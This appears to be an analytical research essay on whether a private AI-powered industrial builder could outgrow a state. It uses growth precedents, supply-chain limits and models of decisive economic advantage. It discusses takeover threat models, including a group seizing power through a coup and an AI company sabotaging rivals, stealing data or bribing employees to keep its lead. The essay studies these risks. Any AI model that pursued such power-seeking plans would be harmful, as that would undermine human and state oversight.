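Few manufacturers of large machines have grown as much in recent decades as Tesla. It delivered about 2,650 Model S sedans in 2012 (Electric Cars Report, *Tesla Delivered 2,650 Model S Electric Sedans Last Year*, 2013) and 1.81 million cars in 2023, 38 percent more than in 2022 (Tesla, 2024). That is a 680-fold increase, or 9.4 doublings, slightly more than a builder with $10 billion needs to match American manufacturing.

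| Period | Deliveries per year | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2,650 to 22,500 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 2013–17 | 22,500 to 103,000 | 2.2 | 22 months |
| 2017–20 | 103,000 to 500,000 | 2.3 | 16 months |
| 2020–22 | 500,000 to 1.31 million | 1.4 | 17 months |
| 2022–23 | 1.31 million to 1.81 million | 0.5 | 26 months |
| 2023–24 | 1.81 million to 1.79 million | none | – |

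Over the eleven years to 2023, each doubling took 14 months on average. But the first three came partly from comparing a full year with a partial one, because Tesla began delivering the Model S in the middle of 2012 and delivered 2,400 of that year's cars in the last quarter. From 2013, its first full year of production, to 2023, there were only 6.3 doublings, which took 19 months each on average.

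Tesla's growth stopped in 2024, when deliveries fell to 1,789,226, according to Just Auto's *Tesla registers annual vehicle delivery drop in 2024*. Deliveries fell again in 2025, to about 1.64 million. They have since partly recovered: Tesla's quarterly figures add up to 1.75 million for the twelve months to June 2026, 3 percent below 2023.

Tesla's factories could have made more than 2.3 million cars a year by the end of 2024, so a lack of buyers probably ended its run of doublings. A builder that uses its machines to make more machines doesn't need buyers in the same way, so in that respect Tesla's record understates how long such a builder could keep growing.

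In another respect, Tesla's record overstates the growth to expect from a builder picked in advance, because Tesla stands out for having succeeded. Many other new carmakers of the same period failed after a doubling or two, or never delivered a car.

### Chinese steel

China is the obvious country to examine because no other large economy has industrialised as quickly in recent decades. Steel is a convenient measure of industrial growth because a tonne in 1952 is roughly comparable to a tonne in 2020.

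| Period | Steel output per year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2000 | 1.35 million to 128 million tonnes | 7.3 years |
| 2000–05 | 128 million to 355 million tonnes | 3.4 years |
| 2005–10 | 355 million to 639 million tonnes | 5.9 years |
| 2010–20 | 639 million to 1,065 million tonnes | 14 years |
| 2020–24 | 1,065 million to 1,005 million tonnes | none |

China therefore achieved more than nine doublings, but they took 68 years. At its fastest pace, which it kept up from 2000 to 2005, nine doublings would take 31 years and twelve would take 41.

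As with Tesla, growth ended when customers needed less. The collapse of the property boom reduced demand for steel, and the government has tried to hold down output since 2021. China's steel industry also had outside help as it grew. It imported most of its iron ore, bought foreign machinery, and could hire from the hundreds of millions of people leaving China's farms.

Solar power has kept doubling for longer than either. The world had roughly one gigawatt of solar panels in 2000 and about 2,000 gigawatts in 2024. That is eleven doublings, each taking a little over two years. Solar is a better precedent for the number of doublings than for their speed. At the same pace, a builder with $1 billion would need about 27 years to match American manufacturing.

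### Why one product can outgrow its economy

The gap between five months for American tanks and 3.4 years for Chinese steel has a simple explanation. A product's output can rise because the whole economy grows, or because the product takes a larger share of the economy. In doublings, the two add up:

> doublings of the product = doublings of the economy + doublings of its share

American industrial output roughly doubled between 1940 and 1943, while tank output doubled six and a half times. About five and a half of those doublings therefore came from devoting a larger share of industry to tanks. Car companies stopped making cars and switched their workers, steel and machine tools to war production. Tesla's growth depended even more on taking a larger share, in its case of world car production, which was only slightly higher in 2023 than in 2012. Tesla bought its presses, robots, steel and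 chips from suppliers who already made them in large quantities for other customers.

A self-reproducing base can't grow this way for long. If it makes everything it needs, it can't take a larger share of resources from a wider economy, so it can grow only by building more of everything. The tank and Tesla records are therefore weak evidence that such a base could double every year, though they do show that organisations can install machines, train staff and manage suppliers at that speed.

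A small builder would be somewhere in between. It can grow the way Tesla did until its purchases of steel, gears and electricity become large compared with what its suppliers can make.

The slow growth of whole economies is weak evidence too, because they had the limits that Binder describes: workers were scarce, and households consumed much of the output. China could move people from farms to steelworks, but each worker still took about eighteen years to grow up. A fully automated base might therefore double in less than 3.4 years.

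Staffing matters much less for a single product. Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 very large plants needed to make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. The companies could train most of them during the year or so of construction. At the staffing RoboFab plans, the same floor area would need nearly 800,000 people, though larger plants should need fewer per robot. Even 800,000 is only about 6 percent of the American manufacturing workforce. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the records of fast-growing products about how much an economy would gain if it no longer needed workers.

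A government at war can also order car companies to make tanks and decide who gets the steel, while a private builder has to outbid other customers. A group secretly planning to seize power can't appeal to patriotism either. But Denain and Rivière point out that robots able to replace much of human manual labour would be worth far more than any of these wartime products, so investors might provide more money than governments did.

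### How long a factory takes to build

Tesla's plant in Shanghai is the best-known case of rapid construction. The company broke ground in January 2019 and was making trial cars eight months later. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China with an unlimited budget, although ten to twelve is more usual there. In most Western countries a comparable project takes two years or more.

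Converting an existing plant narrows the difference. A complete refit of an American car factory can take six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones.

A new factory can start producing in less than two years, even in the United States. Chrysler broke ground on a tank plant near Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first tank there the following April. Much of today's delay comes from permits, power connections and a shortage of construction crews. Robots could do the crews' work, but a builder would still need the permits.

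The location therefore makes a real difference to how long the growth takes. With the lag formula and Binder's rate of 0.79 a year, a base would double about every 13 months if its plants take eight months to build, and about every 17 months if they take two years. Nine doublings would take the slower base three years longer.

### Gears, then everything else

A shortage of purchased parts can stop a robot maker's growth even when it has enough factories. At present, gear reducers would run out first, at about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière calculate this limit from a yearly world output of about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers, with six planetary and four cycloidal ones in a typical humanoid. They assume that nobody else buys any.

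From 54,000 humanoids a year, the limit is 3.2 doublings away, which the industry would cover in less than two years at seven months per doubling. It would reach the limit sooner if robots became more dexterous, because each finger joint may need its own small reducer. If hands like those of Tesla's humanoid, with about 50 actuators each, became standard, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Current reducer output would then be enough for about 170,000 robots, and the limit would be 1.6 doublings closer.

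Reducer makers can expand, though. Their parts have to be accurate to micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and they don't need clean rooms. Under present plans, output would roughly double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a large jump in demand. If that took three years, output would double every seven to eleven months, about as fast as American fighter production did in the war.

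More reducers would not remove the problem for long, because other parts would soon run short as well.

| Part | Humanoids per year that present world output could supply | Doublings beyond the reducer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 0 |
| Torque sensors and precision encoders | 1.25 million | 1.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 1.6 |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 2.3 |
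| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 3.2 |

Denain and Rivière warn that public data on some of these parts is poor and that the true limits are probably higher. Even so, within about three doublings of the first shortage, a robot maker would need most of its specialised suppliers to grow as fast as it did. The companies that supply them with bearings, special steel and grinding machines would come under pressure later. Common parts would take much longer to run short. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them.

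## What if the state grows too?

So far the state's industry has been a fixed target, but a state keeps building factories while the builder catches up. If the builder's base grows at a continuous rate g_b and the state's industry at a rate g_s, only the difference between the two rates closes the gap:

> time to parity = ln(target / seed) / (g_b − g_s)

The following times are for a builder who starts with $1 billion, doubles it every year and wants to match American manufacturing, a gap of 12.4 doublings.

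| State's industry | Time to parity | Growth of the state's industry by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 12.4 years | none |
| Grows 3 percent a year | 13.0 years | 1.5-fold |
| Doubles every five years | 15.5 years | 9-fold |
| Doubles every two years | 24.8 years | 5,400-fold |
| Doubles every 20 months | 31 years | 400,000-fold |
| Doubles every year | never | – |

Ordinary economic growth in the state makes little difference. Growth of 3 percent a year delays the builder by about half a year. Even if the state doubled its industry every five years, roughly the pace of China's electricity output in the mid-2000s, the delay would be only three years. A slower builder, who doubles every two years, needs an extra 2.3 years if the state grows at 3 percent.

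Catching up takes much longer if the state automates its own factories. A builder who reinvested everything would gain only 0.4 doublings a year on a state that, as in Binder's example, reinvests half of its output and doubles its industry every 20 months. Binder thinks half may be too low, because countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another.

The two longest times in the table are not realistic forecasts. A 5,400-fold increase would give American manufacturing about $29,000 trillion of capital, more than 70 times what the world has now. Fuel, ore and land would run short long before that. A builder with $1 billion would therefore probably never catch a state that doubled its industry every two years, unless the builder could keep growing after the state had stopped.

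### What does a head start buy?

The builder does best if it grows for some years before the state begins to. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That is true of two countries that start equal, but a builder with $1 billion starts at 1/5,400 of American manufacturing and reaches only about 1/1,350 after two years. If the state then begins to grow just as fast, the ratio stays there.

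If the state grows as fast as the builder after the head start, the builder has to complete all the doublings during the head start to catch up. The next table shows the builder's share of American manufacturing at the end of the head start, assuming the builder doubles every year and the state does not grow during that time.

| Head start | Seed of $1 billion | Seed of $10 billion | Seed of $100 billion |
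|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 percent | 0.2 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 2 years | 0.07 percent | 0.7 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 5 years | 0.6 percent | 5.9 percent | 59 percent |
| 8 years | 4.7 percent | 47 percent | 470 percent |

The outcome depends on how many doublings fit into the head start. If each doubling takes six months, the builder gets as far in four years as the table shows for eight.

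A state that decides to automate would also lose about two years because it has the wrong mix of industries. A builder that started with the right machines would gain about two doublings from this delay. A builder with $100 billion would therefore need a head start of a little under four years instead of 5.8.

If the state then reinvests only half of its output, the builder can still close the remaining gap, but slowly. With $10 billion and a five-year head start, the builder has 4.1 doublings left, which take another ten years at 0.4 doublings a year.

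A builder that pays for its factories by selling AI may shorten its own head start. Forethought's article on outgrowing the world describes how this could happen between countries. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American companies would therefore sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, and the AI would show German workers how to build robots in German factories. A private builder's customers at home would automate in the same way, and they are part of the industry it is trying to match.

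If American manufacturing grows at 3 percent a year, a builder who starts with $1 billion and sells nothing reaches parity in 13 years. If the builder's sales enable American manufacturers to double their capacity every two years, the income from those sales must make the seed about 60 times larger for the builder to reach parity in the same time.

### When growth speeds up with size

All these sums assume that a large base grows no faster than a small one. Davidson thinks this could change after AGI, because an economy could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, Y:

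> growth rate = kY

where k is a constant. If the economy starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is

> Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The predicted output goes to infinity as kY₀t approaches 1, so the formula must fail before then. While the formula holds, a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

Forethought illustrates the advantage of size with two countries on the same growth path, one of them 50 percent larger. At today's growth of 3 percent a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead, and it keeps that 14-year lead as growth speeds up. Once its output has doubled every two years for 14 years, it is seven doublings ahead, so it is 128 times as large as the other country and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

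A builder that starts small has almost no hope of catching up with the state if growth rates rise with size. If the growth rate were proportional to size and the state's first doubling took a year, a builder at 1/5,400 of the state's size would need 5,400 years for its first doubling. Forethought's estimate is milder, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of production. The next table uses that estimate to give the builder's initial doubling time if the state is also fully automated and doubles in a year, and each side learns only from its own production.

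| Growth rate doubles after every | Seed of $1 billion | Seed of $10 billion | Seed of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 5,400 years | 540 years | 54 years |
| Three doublings | 18 years | 8 years | 3.8 years |
| Five doublings | 5.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |

Every builder in the table falls further behind the state. Learning by doing greatly shortens the time a builder needs to catch up when the state's industry isn't growing, but it works against the builder once the state learns too.

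In practice nobody learns only from their own factories. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries which trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three-quarters traded among themselves, the United States could not outgrow them alone unless it first reached more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might achieve that, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. But an eightfold rise is only three doublings, while a builder with $1 billion needs more than twelve.

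He is more convinced by the objection that a country that is behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He thinks even the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group that had already seized the country in a coup might make such an effort, but its industrial lead would come after the takeover, so the group would not have needed it to win power.

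### If the growth rate depends on private technology

A small builder has better prospects if its growth depends on designs that only it has. Davidson said in a comment on Forethought's article that he had at first doubted exclusive designs would be enough for an AI company competing with the rest of the world.

Suppose the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still has more physical capital than the company. In its next doubling, it will build more than the company has ever built, and so learn more from experience. It will then have more capital and better technology, so it will grow faster and the company will never catch up.

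This reasoning assumes that technology improves only as fast as factories turn out more units. Davidson now thinks much smarter AI might learn more from each unit. A company that doubles several times in a row can also apply the lessons of each round to the next, whereas the rest of the world builds the same amount all at once. He sketched a formula that would include these effects:

> pace of improvement = (K^a × C^b)^λ × A^(−β)

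K is the physical capital produced, C is the amount of thinking by AI and people, and A is the present level of technology. The weights a and b add to 1. The exponent λ accounts for the benefit of working in sequence, and β accounts for new ideas getting harder to find.

How much private AI can help a small seed depends on the weights given to production and thinking. If each has a weight of one-half, a builder with 1/5,400 of the state's production needs 5,400 times as much thinking to improve at the same pace from the same level. If production has a weight of one-third, the builder needs 73 times as much. If production has a weight of two-thirds, the builder needs 29 million times as much. Nobody has measured these weights for an automated economy.

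Such ratios are conceivable for a short period. Davidson estimates that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. That is at least 4,000 times as much thinking. With equal weights, a builder with $1 billion could then improve its machines almost as fast as the state, but only until the state had similar AI.

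### Could a company or a small country outgrow the world?

Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, held a debate under Forethought's article. One of their main disagreements is how long a leader would have such AI to itself. Kokotajlo thinks even a country the size of Israel, or a single company, could outgrow everyone else.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a fairly short lead in AI could be enough to dominate the world. A 30-year lead in technology was probably enough in the industrial age, so if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

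In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew part of that argument. He compared two rivals to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, however, the lead in seconds shrinks. Similarly, a company that gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research loses most of its head start as research speeds up. It keeps the full head start only if it makes its own discoveries and doesn't share them.

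In the debate with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that people copy at human speed. If one country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take its products apart and work out how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since the copier starts with more clues. It turned out that Davidson was assuming both sides had superintelligent AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming only the leader did.

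Davidson then granted that a six-month lead in a very fast software explosion might leave rivals too slow to copy the leader. But once the software explosion had slowed down and rivals had equally good AI, they could catch up if factory growth would continue for many more years. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time rivals had comparable AI, the leader would already have more than half of the world's productive capacity, weighted by its usefulness for further growth.

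In Kokotajlo's account, the leader is a small country with few factories or mines, so it sells software, drugs, films, video games and consulting to buy minerals, materials and labour. It keeps its best AI and machines for itself and sells the second best. Selling products such as video games is better than selling AI that automates other countries' factories, because they don't help rivals build robots. But the plan works only while other countries are willing to trade ore and machine tools for money that, according to Kokotajlo, becomes almost worthless once the leader has outgrown them.

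Some sellers, such as the chip-machine maker ASML, would have a strong bargaining position. ASML could demand a large share of the leading AI company's profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-best company. Any share it took would slow the leader down and could make a rival richer. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader might steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its employees or offer its suppliers more money. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such companies keep secrets in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection, and he thought going through the suppliers would take too long.

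Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might keep its monopoly for years by sabotaging its rivals. ASML could then no longer wait for a better customer. Kokotajlo thought a company would be willing to break the law to sabotage its rivals, or might persuade the government to merge all AI projects into one and put the company's leaders in charge. Davidson objected that victims might detect a cyberattack, that laws take time to pass, and that governments usually don't want one firm to control a critical technology.

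Kokotajlo's small country needs a head start of months or more, and it must not be attacked or effectively embargoed. Davidson's company needs AI that no one else has, capital that doubles extremely fast, and a government that does not intervene. Kokotajlo and Davidson agree there is more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like nanobots in under three months. Such technology would make most estimates based on ordinary factories irrelevant.

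The condition about governments is hardest to accept for a builder inside the United States. The American government can send inspectors into an American factory, whereas a foreign country can't send them into Israel. Nuclear weapons can also outweigh an economic lead. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the United States cannot dominate North Korea despite having an economy 1,000 times as large.

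Matching a single state is easier than outgrowing the world, but a short lead still leaves little time to do it. With the $250 billion and six-month lead of Davidson's most plausible version, a company would need to double every six weeks to match American manufacturing before the lead ran out. Doubling every three months would bring it to $1 trillion by then, less than a fifth of what it needed, and doubling every year would bring it to about $350 billion.

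### When does a lead last?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes an ordinary first-mover advantage in AI, which fades as others copy and invest, from a "decisive economic advantage". A country has a decisive advantage when better AI, wider use of it and greater investment strengthen one another so much that the gap keeps growing and the follower can't close it in time.

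Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between two blocs of countries in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Using AI improves it, better AI gets more use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and saturation pull the other way. If hardware is plentiful and each bloc's AI does not directly speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

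> β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

Here β is how strongly use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap would shrink on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ each at 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing. If β and ρ were each 0.1, the left-hand side would be 0.01 and the follower would catch up.

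This condition does not depend on the length of the head start. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. About a fifth of the leads faded in each group, and a longer head start mainly made the lasting leads larger. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start.

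Sytsma makes clear that these percentages are not probabilities for the real world. They also depend heavily on the inputs. The model draws the strength of AI's self-improvement at random from a mostly positive range, and any positive value makes the gap grow, so the gap grows in about five-eighths of the runs for that reason alone. Self-improvement also accounts for 96 percent of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. Without it, only about one run in twenty reached a gap that large.

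The blocs in the model start roughly equal, but a private builder with $1 billion starts with 1/5,400 of the capital in American manufacturing. That gap is far larger than the 100-fold gap in income that Sytsma treats as extreme. Even at a 100-fold gap, a leader that invests a tenth of its income in hardware spends ten times the follower's entire output on it every year. If the state used the same AI and reinvested at the same rate, it would have the lasting advantage.

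The builder could have that advantage only if its AI kept improving itself and the state could not get anything similar. Sytsma also tested what a follower can do once the leader's income is five times its own. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and construction prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. The 12 percent rose to about 25 percent when the follower acted earlier. A state facing a small private builder could act earlier still, while its industry was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the builder's.
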